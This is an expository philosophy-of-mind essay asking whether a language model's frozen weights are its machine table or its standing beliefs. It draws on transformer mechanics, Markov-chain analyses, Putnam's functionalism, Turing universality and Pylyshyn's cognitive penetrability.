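# Are a language model's frozen weights its machine table or its standing beliefs?

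## What stays fixed and what changes when a language model runs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network's predictions fit that writing well. After training, an ordinary model in public use runs on those weights, and nothing a user types changes them.

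Philosophers can describe these frozen weights in two ways. The weights can be seen as the rule that takes the machine from one state to the next. Philosophers of mind call a complete statement of such a rule a machine table. The weights can also be seen as holding the model's standing knowledge and beliefs, which are like the thousands of things a person believes while thinking about none of them. Each description seems natural by itself, but philosophers usually take a machine's rules and a thinker's beliefs to be different sorts of thing.

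### One generation step

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. In an example from the chapter *Large Language Models*, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the transformer gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" smaller probabilities.

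*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out the whole procedure for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Later models differ in many details but follow much the same order of steps.

To process the text "The capital of France is", the software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network then turns these numbers into a row of vectors (lists of numbers), one per token. It uses each token's number to look up a vector in one of its weight matrices, and adds another vector that marks the token's position.

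These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying the vector with three weight matrices. It then compares the query at the current position with the key at each position $t$ up to and including the current one:

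$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, and the shares $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share, so the vector at "is" can take in information from "capital" and "France". The shares change with the text, while the matrices that produce queries, keys and values stay the same. The other part of the layer, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. The network adds each part's output to that part's input and passes the sum on.

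After the last layer, one more weight matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Every step in the pseudocode up to this point is deterministic. The software then draws one token at random, with probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the network's probability for that token and $\tau$ is the temperature setting. At $\tau = 1$ the draw follows the network's probabilities, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the most likely token becomes nearly certain to be drawn. If the software draws "Paris", it appends "Paris" to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text.

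Phuong and Hutter write $\theta$ for all the weights together. Their procedure for generating text takes $\theta$ as an input, and none of its lines changes $\theta$. The line that does so belongs to the training procedure:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \nabla \mathrm{loss}(\theta)$$

The loss is high when the network gave low probability to the token that came next. The line moves every weight a small distance, scaled by $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss.

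### How long each ingredient lasts

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from text to probabilities. In the bare pseudocode they last for one step. After the software draws a token, the network computes all of them again for the longer text.

Practical systems avoid most of that repetition. Because no token attends to later ones, adding a token to the end of the text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software can store them in a key-value cache. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) divides the work into a prefilling phase, which computes keys and values for the whole prompt in a single pass, and a decoding phase, which appends one new key-value pair for each generated token. Every layer has its own pairs. The cache therefore consists of activations kept after the step that computed them. As long as it is complete, the text and the weights determine everything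 in it, and storing it only saves time.

*Building py-kvcache* (2026) gives the memory the cache uses per token as the product of the number of layers, two (for a key and a value), the number of key-value heads, the length of each head's vectors, and the bytes per number. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer. For a network with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, vectors of length 128 and two-byte numbers, the cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens.

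Engineers reduce the resources the cache needs in ways that slightly complicate this account. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes methods that score the tokens in the cache and keep only the highest-scoring ones within a fixed budget. After such an eviction, the model's results may differ from what the weights and the full text would have given. Operators can also keep the cache for an opening that many requests share, so some cached pairs outlast the conversation that produced them.

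The context is the text, including both the prompt and generated tokens, that the model conditions on at a given step. It grows during a conversation and normally ends with it. Some chatbots seem to remember their users between conversations, but this doesn't require changing the weights. As the news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's model Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file.

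Production models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi have tens to hundreds of billions of weights, according to Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) contrasts these weights, which are the same for every token, with the growing cache. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that models are usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, and stresses that deployed models learn nothing from their conversations. It adds that companies disclose little about how often they update a model, so a user cannot assume that the weights are the same from one day to the next.

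| Ingredient | What changes it | How long it normally lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Any change in the input | One step |
| Cached keys and values | Each new token adds to them; eviction removes some | One conversation |
| Context | Each message and each generated token | One conversation |
| Weights | Training | Until the next training run |

### What a machine table is

The idea of a machine table is much older than transformers. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, explains it with a very small automaton that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of "1"s. The automaton has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

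| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | Emit "Odd", go to S2 | Emit "Even", go to S1 |

When the machine receives three "1"s, it outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd". For each combination of a state and an input, its table specifies what the machine emits and which state it enters. As the machine runs, each input changes its state, but the table stays the same.

Block also gives a version that accepts "0", and concedes that it gives the wrong output if a "0" comes first. It actually gives the wrong output on every "0". For example, after a single "1" the machine is in S2, and a "0" then makes it emit "Even". Swapping the two words in the row for "0" corrects the error.

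Block holds that the table contains all there is to S1. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states that have these relations to each other, to the inputs and to the outputs. The automaton could be built from gears or transistors, so S1 could be a mechanical state in one machine and an electronic state in another. To realise the automaton, a system must also satisfy the table's conditionals for inputs that never arrive, so a run of matching events is not enough. For example, if somebody shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, one can pair the bucket's successive physical conditions with S1 and S2 and call the heat it gives off its output, but this does not make the bucket a parity detector.

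### Putnam's proposal

In *The nature of mental states* (1975), which dates from 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used machine tables to say what pain is. He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, whereas many materialists of the time identified it with a physical and chemical state of the brain. He modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton. The automaton's table fixes the probability of each next state and each motor output for every combination of a state and a complete set of sensory inputs. A deterministic machine like Block's is the special case in which all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

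Putnam's hypothesis has four clauses. First, all organisms that can feel pain are probabilistic automata. Second, each has a machine table of a certain kind. Third, none can be divided into parts that separately have tables of that kind, a condition Putnam added so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism in pain. Fourth, for each such table there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when some of its inputs belong to the set. Putnam admitted that the first clause is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. The hypothesis therefore depends on what "of a certain kind" means, and Putnam gave only hints about that. The organism needs something like an ordering of preferences, and it must be able to learn from experience. A machine table is fixed, so whatever such an automaton learns has to appear as a change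 in its state.

Putnam's main argument against the brain-state view concerned other species. Octopuses and dogs surely both feel pain, so a defender of the view has to find one physical-chemical state that both animals are in whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam thought this was ambitious, and even more so once the view extends to hunger and every other psychological state. Similar behaviour, by contrast, is at least some reason to suspect similar functional organisation.

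Philosophers generalised the proposal under the name machine-state functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this view identifies a creature's mental states with the states that its machine table specifies. Believing that it will rain would be such a state. It would dispose the believer to take an umbrella after looking at the weather report, but only if the believer also wanted to stay dry. This dependence on other mental states separates the view from the older idea that a belief is simply a tendency to behave in some way. Putnam came to doubt the theory in the 1980s.

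### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, even something trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks that plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought in mind. When he does, perhaps because a colleague walks in wearing one, he has an occurrent belief, a judgment that is active at that time. The rest of the time his belief is dispositional (or standing), which means he holds it while it is inactive.

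The word "dispositional" comes from a wider contrast between what is happening and what would happen. We can truthfully say that a woman asleep in bed runs a six-minute mile if she would run one under some conditions.

Philosophers disagree about what Harry's belief consists in when he isn't thinking about ties. On a common view, a representation with the content "plaid ties are hideous" is stored in his memory, and the belief becomes occurrent when he retrieves it for use in thinking. Dispositionalists hold instead that believing something consists in being prone to act and react in fitting ways, whatever is going on inside the believer. Either account allows a distinction between Harry's passing judgment and his lasting opinion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some standing beliefs are easier to retrieve than others and that different prompts call them up differently.

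### A rule or a belief

A trained model given the words "The capital of France is" will very probably continue with "Paris". The answer was not in the context, and the activations that led to it did not exist before the request arrived. A network with the same layers but random weights would produce gibberish, so something in the trained weights makes the model answer as it does.

People who work on language models describe the weights in terms that fit both views. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* uses "parametric memory" for the knowledge that training has encoded in the weights. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the weights are parameters that determine which function the network computes from text to probabilities. Whether a language model can believe anything is disputed, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that such models might count as believers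 on a wider range of theories than older machines did.

Nobody would say the parity detector believes that a "1" in S1 requires the output "Odd". That is just how the machine works. Harry's opinion of plaid ties is something he thinks, but like the machine's rule, it persists unused for days until something prompts it. Is whatever makes the model answer "Paris" a rule of the machine, a belief the model holds, or both?

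## The weights as a machine table

To describe a language model as one of Putnam's automata, one has to decide what its states are. Mathematicians who study these models usually choose the context. If two conversations have reached the same text by different routes, the network computes the same next-token probabilities for both, so a state needs to include only the text.

### Contexts as states

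Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, work this out for any model that predicts text one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary has $T$ tokens and the model accepts at most $K$ of them, a limit known as its context window. Every sequence of one to $K$ tokens is then a state. At each step the software draws a token $v$ and appends it to the context $s$. If the window is already full, the oldest token drops out. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses the name "shift map" for this operation on a full window. With $\theta$ for the weights and $p_\theta(v \mid s)$ for the probability that the network gives to $v$ after $s$, the probability of going from $s$ to another context $s'$ is

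$$P(s' \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_\theta(v \mid s) & \text{if } s' = \mathrm{shift}(s, v) \text{ for some token } v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A process of this kind is a Markov chain: the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the latest token is not enough to serve as the state, since what follows "is" depends on the words before it, but the whole window is enough. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) builds the same chain, padding short contexts with a dummy token so that all states have equal length.

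This chain runs by itself, whereas Putnam's automata receive inputs. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, the philosopher Rescorla describes a machine with inputs by a set of states, a set of inputs, a starting state, and a transition function that takes each state and input to a next state. One input can be a null input, for steps at which nothing arrives. Rescorla treats only deterministic machines but considers the extension to random ones straightforward. For a chatbot, a token from the user is added to the context with certainty, and on a null input the machine draws the next token itself.

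The construction assumes that the network computes each step from the retained tokens alone. Software that slides the window forward but keeps its old cached keys and values breaks this assumption, because above the first layer those vectors carry information from tokens that have left the window. The state would then have to include the cache as well as the text. There are quite different ways to divide a language model into machine and state, but this one stays closest to Putnam.

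### A machine with two tokens

A very small model shows all the parts. Its only tokens are 0 and 1, and its window holds two of them, $s_1$ (the older) and $s_2$ (the newer). The probability that the next token is 1 is

$$p(1 \mid s_1 s_2) = \sigma(2 s_1 - s_2 + b), \qquad b = 0,$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the context 10, the sum is 2 and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. The same calculation for the other full contexts gives the complete table.

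| State | Sum | Probability of 1 | Next state after 1 | Probability of 0 | Next state after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.50 | 01 | 0.50 | 00 |
| 01 | −1 | 0.27 | 11 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 | 01 | 0.12 | 00 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.73 | 11 | 0.27 | 10 |

If the machine starts in 10 and draws a 1, the older 1 drops out and the state becomes 01. From there it will probably draw a 0 and return to 10. Whichever state it starts in, over a long run it spends about 31 per cent of its time in each of 01, 10 and 11, and 7 per cent in 00. Zekri and colleagues prove that every model of the kind they describe has a unique long-run distribution like this. The prompt therefore eventually stops mattering, though this can take a very long time.

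The three numbers 2, −1 and 0 are this model's weights. They determine all four rows, but none of them is an entry in the table. Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 changes every row, to 0.73, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.88, whereas someone editing a written table could change just one. The weights also determine the rows only in combination with the formula. If the formula multiplied $s_2$ by 2 and $s_1$ by −1, the same three weights would give 0.88 for 01 and 0.27 for 10.

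The software's sampling settings also change the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, it divides each sum by 0.5 before applying $\sigma$, which raises the probability of a 1 after 10 from 0.88 to 0.98. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. With both settings on, a 0 can never follow 10. Zekri and colleagues ran a small model of their own with the same weights at three temperatures. Its chain settled into its long-run distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2. A running system's machine table therefore depends on its weights, architecture and sampling settings.

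### The size of GPT-2's table

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2 in four sizes, all with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024. They gave the smallest 117 million parameters, a figure that OpenAI later corrected to 124 million. The number of full-length contexts is

$$50{,}257^{1024} \approx 10^{4814}.$$

There is only about one shorter context for every 50,000 full-length ones. Each context needs a row of 50,257 probabilities. By comparison, the universe contains about $10^{78}$ atoms, according to *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016).

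Even if GPT-2 could see only one token at a time, its table would have about 2.5 billion entries, some twenty times the number of weights in the small model. So the weights cannot literally be the table. They are a compact description of it, and a single pass through the network computes any row from them. One could pick any of the $10^{4814}$ contexts, including ones nobody will ever type, and get its 50,257 probabilities almost at once.

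A state, by contrast, takes up very little space. Each token in GPT-2's vocabulary needs about 15.6 bits, so 2 kilobytes are enough to record the model's current context. The weights take up about 500 megabytes at four bytes each.

### Function, table and program

A function pairs each input with an output. A table lists the pairs, and a program is a finite set of instructions for working out the output from the input. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 is in effect using a table, as *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) observes of a similar case. Someone who adds up seven eights is following a program to compute the same function.

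Philosophers often speak of machine tables without separating these, and for small machines the difference hardly matters. Rescorla's example is a controller for a lift with two floors, a door and four buttons, and its table has sixteen entries. He allows a machine's instructions to be specified with a table, a transition function or a programming language. Like Block, he requires a system that implements the machine to satisfy its conditionals even for inputs that never arrive. A computer running GPT-2 meets a probabilistic version of that condition. It has no stored row for most contexts, but given such a context it would produce tokens with the right probabilities.

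With the architecture and sampling settings held fixed, GPT-2's weights determine which transition function the machine has, and they help make all its conditionals true. This is probably the most defensible sense in which the weights are its machine table. The function does not determine the weights, however, since different weights can compute the same function.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and a short table can govern what it does in an endless number of situations. Hensel's *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back* takes an example from the logician Stephen Kleene, a machine whose table has two entries. On a 1, the machine leaves the 1 in place and moves right. On a 0, it prints a 1 and stops. If it starts at the left end of a row of 1s, it adds one more to the end. The same two entries work for rows of any length, whereas a list that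 paired every possible tape with its successor would be infinite.

A program need not be smaller than the table, however. ArthurChiao (2023), in *[译] GPT 是如何工作的*, translates into Chinese a notebook by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy built a tiny GPT with two tokens and a window of three. It has eight states, counting only full windows, so its table fits in eight lines, but the network has 12,656 weights. Karpathy produced the table by running the network on each context in turn, and Zekri and colleagues filled in a 14-state table for their small model the same way. Both tables recorded what the networks computed, and the networks did not use them.

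Karpathy adds that this analysis quickly breaks down when text comes in from outside, for example from a search engine, because so many new states appear. This seems to be a practical worry, because if the states are all the contexts that fit in the window, a pasted search result takes the machine to a state that was already among them. However, the table cannot give the probability that the result will arrive.

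### Contexts that never occurred in training

The difference between a table and a program matters most for contexts absent from the training data. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's table has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries, compared with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. Nearly every row therefore has no example in the training data.

Someone who fills in a table by counting has nothing to write in such a row, but the two-token model still gives it a value. Suppose the training data consists of separate three-token snippets, none of which begins with 11. In those that begin with 00, 01 and 10, the third token is a 1 in 50, 27 and 88 per cent of cases. To match these figures, $b$ must be 0, the weight on $s_2$ must be −1, and the weight on $s_1$ must be 2, respectively. The row for 11 is then $\sigma(2 - 1 + 0)$, or 0.73.

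The answer may be wrong, because the model would still give 0.73 even if the source of the snippets almost never produced a 1 after 11. No choice of the three numbers would let this formula match a source that produced a 1 when the two previous tokens differed and a 0 when they matched, because if the sums for 01 and 10 are positive and the sum for 00 is negative, the sum for 11 must also be positive. The model can fill a gap in its data only because its formula rules out most possible tables.

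Karpathy's network gave a similar but less tidy result. He trained it for 50 steps on the sequence 111101111011110, in which the only three-token contexts are 111, 110, 101 and 011, so it never saw 000. Before training, the network gave 0 and 1 nearly equal chances after 000. Afterwards it favoured 1 by about three to one. Karpathy attributes this to the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in certain ways. But nine of the twelve tokens it was trained to predict were 1s, which is also three to one, so it may have learned little more than that 1s are common.

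In large models, the transfer between contexts is much richer. Aboulalaâ explains it by the vectors that the network computes. Contexts with similar continuations get similar vectors, so training on one changes the predictions for the others, which he says a lookup table cannot do. A finished table could contain exactly the same probabilities, but a table has no way to work out its missing rows from the ones already filled in.

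Zekri and colleagues try to measure the advantage. The data needed to fill in the table by counting grows roughly with the number of states, $T^K$, while their bound on the data a transformer needs grows only in proportion to $T$. The bound assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, and it covers only the average error over text of the kind the model learned from. Most of GPT-2's $10^{4814}$ contexts are gibberish that no such text would contain. The network has rows for these contexts too, but the bound gives little assurance about what those rows contain.

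It may seem surprising that any short description is good enough, and Lin and colleagues raise the same puzzle about pictures. Specifying an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs in black-and-white images of a million pixels would take a list of $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ probabilities, yet networks with millions of weights or fewer do the job well. Lin and colleagues answer that networks can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions, but that this fraction tends to include the functions people care about, because the physical world has regularities such as symmetry and things mostly affect what is near them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that this leaves out the more interesting question of how training finds the functions that work. The objection seems right, since a short description can exist without any practical way of finding it.

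### Whether the size of the program matters

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation history up to some generous length, along with what a certain person would say next. The table would not fit in the universe, but it is finite, so a finite automaton could in principle reply as that person would. GPT-2's table has the same form, but with probabilities instead of fixed replies.

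The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could converse perfectly and understand nothing. Aaronson reports that many of Searle's critics agreed that a giant table would not understand its replies, but thought that a compact program with the same replies would be different. They argued that one could explain its small size only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can reason. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but declines to say whether it is correct.

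If the critics are right, the machine-table reading leaves out something important about the weights, because a table and a program can share a transition function while only the program has anything like concepts inside it. But a program can be compact without having anything like concepts. If the two-token model were extended to a window of 1,000 tokens, with one weight for each position, its 1,001 numbers would fix about $10^{301}$ rows, yet it would only add up weighted digits. The critics' argument therefore depends as much on the quality of the conversation as on the size of the program.

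## Whether weights are part of the machine or part of its state

Treating GPT-2's weights as a description of its machine table requires leaving them out of the machine's state, which then consists of the context alone. But a computer running GPT-2 holds both the weights and the context in memory, and its software reads both, so one could just as well count the weights as part of the state.

### Three descriptions of one system

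The inference code is the software that runs the generation procedure, specifying what to multiply and add and when to draw a token. It reads the weights from a separate file. The inference code, the weights, the context and the training rule can be divided into machine and state in at least three ways.

| Description | Machine | State | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inference code together with the weights | Context | Replaces the machine with another one |
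| B | Inference code | Weights (read-only) and context | Overwrites part of the state from outside |
| C | Inference code and training rule | Weights (slowly changing) and context | Takes the machine from one state to the next |

On description A, the two-token model with weights 2, −1 and 0 is a machine with four states, and it goes from state 10 to state 01 with probability 0.88. On description B, the formula is the machine and the weights are part of its state, so the same transition is from (2, −1, 0; 10) to (2, −1, 0; 01). The table for B also has rows for other weights. For example, from (−1, 2, 0; 10) the probability of a 1 is 0.27.

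If $f$ is the function that the inference code computes from the weights $\theta$ and the context $s$, then one gets A from B by holding $\theta$ fixed:

$$f_\theta(s) = f(\theta, s).$$

No step in B changes $\theta$. B's states therefore fall into separate groups, one for each setting of the weights, and the machine never leaves the group it starts in. Each group is a complete copy of one A machine. For the small GPT-2, with 32 bits per weight, there are about $10^{1{,}200{,}000{,}000}$ groups, nearly all of which would produce gibberish.

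Description C adds inputs that specify the actual next token. Suppose the two-token model is in state 10 and the next token in the training text is a 0, which the model gave a probability of 0.12. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Its gradient is 0.88 for the weight on $s_1$ and for $b$, and 0 for the weight on $s_2$, because $s_2$ was 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, the training rule changes the weights from (2, −1, 0) to about (1.91, −1, −0.09), and the probability of a 1 after 10 falls from 0.88 to 0.86.

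One of Putnam's automata can learn only by changing its state. Training is learning in this sense on description C, but on description A no machine learns anything during training, because each step replaces one machine with a slightly different one.

### Tables written on tapes

A theorem of Alan Turing's shows why the weights can be correctly described both as part of the machine and as part of its state. He proved that there is a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a coded copy of that machine's table.

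Kleene's machine for adding a 1 to the end of a row of 1s has two entries in its table. An engineer could wire these entries into a device, or write them in code on a universal machine's tape, next to the row. The universal machine would read a symbol from the row, find the matching entry, carry it out and repeat. Both devices would lengthen the row by one. The entry "on a 0, print a 1 and stop" is part of the table of Kleene's machine, but for the universal machine it is on the tape.

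In their 1988 critique of neural-network models of the mind, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn call the universal machine "rule-explicit" about the machine it simulates, because it contains a representation of that machine's rules. The simulated machine can be "rule-implicit", meaning that it follows its rules without representing them. A computer running GPT-2 realises both a simulating machine and a simulated one. The weights are data for the inference code, and they help to fix the machine table of the machine that the code simulates.

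The same argument applies to the inference code, which is itself stored in memory. If the processor is the machine, both the code and the weights are data. But the process has to stop somewhere, because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, a computer cannot have all its functions in the form of an explicit program. They compare this with a Lewis Carroll story in which Achilles writes down each rule of inference as a further premise and the Tortoise still draws no conclusion. Likewise, a file of weights on a disk generates no text until something applies it.

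Some of the context can also be counted as part of the machine. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) built a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols, with 2,027 rules that let it simulate a small universal Turing machine. At each step, it looks up the first two symbols in its list of rules, adds the one or two symbols from the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. The researchers then found a single system prompt (a text that operators place before a conversation) that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly, with no change to its weights.

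Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer. The result requires a temperature of zero. It also requires software that moves along the string and adds each answer to the far end, and chatbots don't normally have such software. They count the system prompt as part of the machine, but under description A, the prompt is context and therefore state. The string can also hold the coded table of another machine, such as Kleene's.

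Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the demonstration with Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct and a smaller system of 1,857 rules. They also got networks with random weights to apply all the rules by training only an encoder and a decoder, which translated between the Lag system's symbols and the networks' inputs and outputs. Each architecture they tried succeeded above some minimum size. They infer that training makes a model's computing power easier to use through prompts but doesn't create that power.

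The trained encoder and decoder may account for much of the result, so the experiment shows less about random weights than it first seems to. Even so, it suggests that the ability to simulate other machines doesn't distinguish trained weights from random ones. Random weights lack information, such as the name of France's capital. This makes it more natural to think of trained weights as information that a general-purpose machine holds, as in B and C.

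Putnam's definition of mental states doesn't settle whether weights are part of the machine or part of its state. In 1988 he recalled that his original functionalism defined mental states by "Turing machine states and loadings of the memory" (quoted in the reading note *p. 59 on functionalism*), where the memory is the machine's tape. If the weights count as memory, they can help determine a model's mental states in the same way as the context does. In *The Mind as Neural Software*, Piccinini wants theorists to specify which component each state belongs to. He assigns a Turing machine's states to the active device that reads and writes, and treats the tape as a separate component.

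### How fast each part changes

One reason to count the weights as part of the machine is that they stay the same while the state changes. If a model generates 1,000 tokens in a conversation, its context changes 1,000 times without any change to its weights. For someone studying a single conversation, this clearly supports description A.

The answer is different over a longer period, because the weights change at every step of training and a company may release several versions of a model in a year. A historian of the model would probably prefer description C. Rate of change also misclassifies some things. An operator may use the same system prompt in thousands of conversations, but it is still ordinary text in the context.

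A state can last a long time. Piccinini describes a computer's program as a stable state of one of its physical components that persists when the computer is idle or switched off. Someone may believe for forty years that plaid ties are hideous, and nobody would conclude that this belief is part of their mental machinery.

### What happens when memory grows

Fodor and Pylyshyn offer a test that doesn't depend on speed. A Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its table, so its memory and its program are separate. The networks they were criticising have no tape, and their weights are their "only form of memory". Giving such a network more memory requires adding units, which changes the connections between units and so changes the network's computational structure.

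Fodor and Pylyshyn used this point to argue that the mind is not such a network. They held that a person's knowledge of a language covers sentences of any length, and that only limited memory and attention stop people from understanding very long ones. Giving a speaker pencil and paper can help without changing what they know. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that explaining this requires a system whose memory can grow while its program stays the same.

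By their test, a language model's weights belong to the machine. If engineers widen GPT-2's feed-forward layers to make room for more facts, they get a network with different connections. Transformers also have a memory that the older networks lacked, a cache that grows with the text. The context can therefore grow like a tape while the weights stay fixed like a program, which fits description A, but it can grow only until it fills the window. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so a longer window would need extra weights.

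However, the test assumes that the network is the machine. GPT-2 came in four sizes, and the same inference code can run all of them, given the right weights file and a few numbers that specify the dimensions. If the code is the machine, a larger weights file is like a longer tape and requires no change to the instructions. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves describe networks this way at one point, when they list the connections and weights among the inputs to the function that a network computes. Their test is good evidence that memory and program are inseparable within a network, but it cannot show that the machine is the network rather than the code.

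### What explains the output

Perhaps the right description is the one needed to explain what the system does. Piccinini distinguishes devices that merely compute, such as many pocket calculators, from computers that compute by executing programs. Such a computer has a processor, and some strings in its memory are instructions that determine which operation the processor performs on other strings, the data. Piccinini argues that there is a fact about which program a processor is executing at any moment. An expert could retrieve the program and write it down, instruction by instruction.

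When GPT-2 runs on an ordinary computer, the instructions are in the inference code. The processor calculates next-token probabilities with the same sequence of multiplications and additions, whatever the weights' values. The weights are therefore data rather than instructions, as in description B.

But this is a fact about the computer, and the same network could run on something else. Suppose a factory built GPT-2 as an electrical circuit in which each weight was the resistance of a different wire. The circuit would have no inference code, and no part of it would read the weights as data, so description B would be false of it. Description A would still be true, and the circuit would assign every token the same probability as GPT-2 does on a computer. If weights could hold beliefs only when they were data, moving a model from a computer to the circuit would remove its beliefs without changing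 any of its answers. A functionalist who thinks a mind could be made of gears or transistors can hardly accept that result.

The description that is most useful in an explanation also depends on the question, so explanatory use doesn't give us one description for all questions. To explain why a model changed its answer after a user's third message, we hold the weights fixed and point to the new text, as in A. To explain why this year's version can name an election winner that last year's could not, we have to mention training, as in C.

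### What beliefs can alter

Philosophers and psychologists use the term "functional architecture" for the part of a mind that corresponds to the machine. It consists of the fixed mechanisms of a cognitive system, as opposed to the representations they operate on. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, proposes a way to recognise it. A pattern in someone's behaviour is cognitively penetrable if changing what the person believes or wants would alter the pattern in a way that makes sense given the change. Patterns that come from the architecture are not penetrable.

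Red and yellow look orange when mixed, whatever the viewer believes about colours, so that pattern could be due to architecture. Pylyshyn would have stayed at home from a conference if someone had persuaded him that it was cancelled, so his attendance could not be due to architecture. He applied the same test to experiments on mental images, in which people take longer to report on parts of an image that are further from where they are focusing. Some psychologists took this delay as evidence about the mechanism of imagery. But the delay can disappear when people imagine a situation in which they believe their attention would jump instantly between places. Pylyshyn concluded that the delay came from what people knew about looking at real scenes.

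A model's weights pass Pylyshyn's test for architecture. He allows architecture to change through processes such as growth and chemistry, and rules out only changes that are rational responses to what the thinker believes. A prompt doesn't change frozen weights at all. If a user writes that France has moved its capital to Lyon, the model may answer "Lyon" for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same. Some researchers compare the effect of a prompt to a change of weights, and a few systems do update their weights in use. Training changes the weights, but not as a rational response to beliefs, because the training rule lowers the loss on false sentences as readily as on true ones.

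But the weights also carry the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and facts like this are supposed to be in the representations. A defender of description A could reply that architecture sometimes carries facts too. Pylyshyn's example is early vision, the stage that recovers a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. Countless scenes could have produced any one image, but the visual system usually arrives at one, and usually the right one. It behaves as if it assumed that light comes from above and that most surfaces are smooth. Nobody thinks it looks up a statement of these assumptions, because they are implicit in how it works. Pylyshyn also suggests that the brain may have the rules of grammar compiled into its architecture, so that people conform to them without consulting them, and he would prefer not to call this knowledge.

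The comparison with vision is not very close. The assumptions of early vision play no part in other processes, and nothing the viewer learns about the scene changes how they operate. A model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France to answer a quiz question, plan a train journey or translate an article about the French government, and a story about a France governed from Lyon can override that fact. The model's habit of answering "Paris" is therefore penetrable, even though the story leaves the weights unchanged.

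A pattern that no prompt alters cannot be what makes something architecture. A defender of A could point out that the network always assigns the same probability to "Paris" when given exactly the same text, but a similar claim holds for every row of every machine table. If people are Putnam's automata, it holds for them too, including for all the patterns in their behaviour that depend on what they believe.

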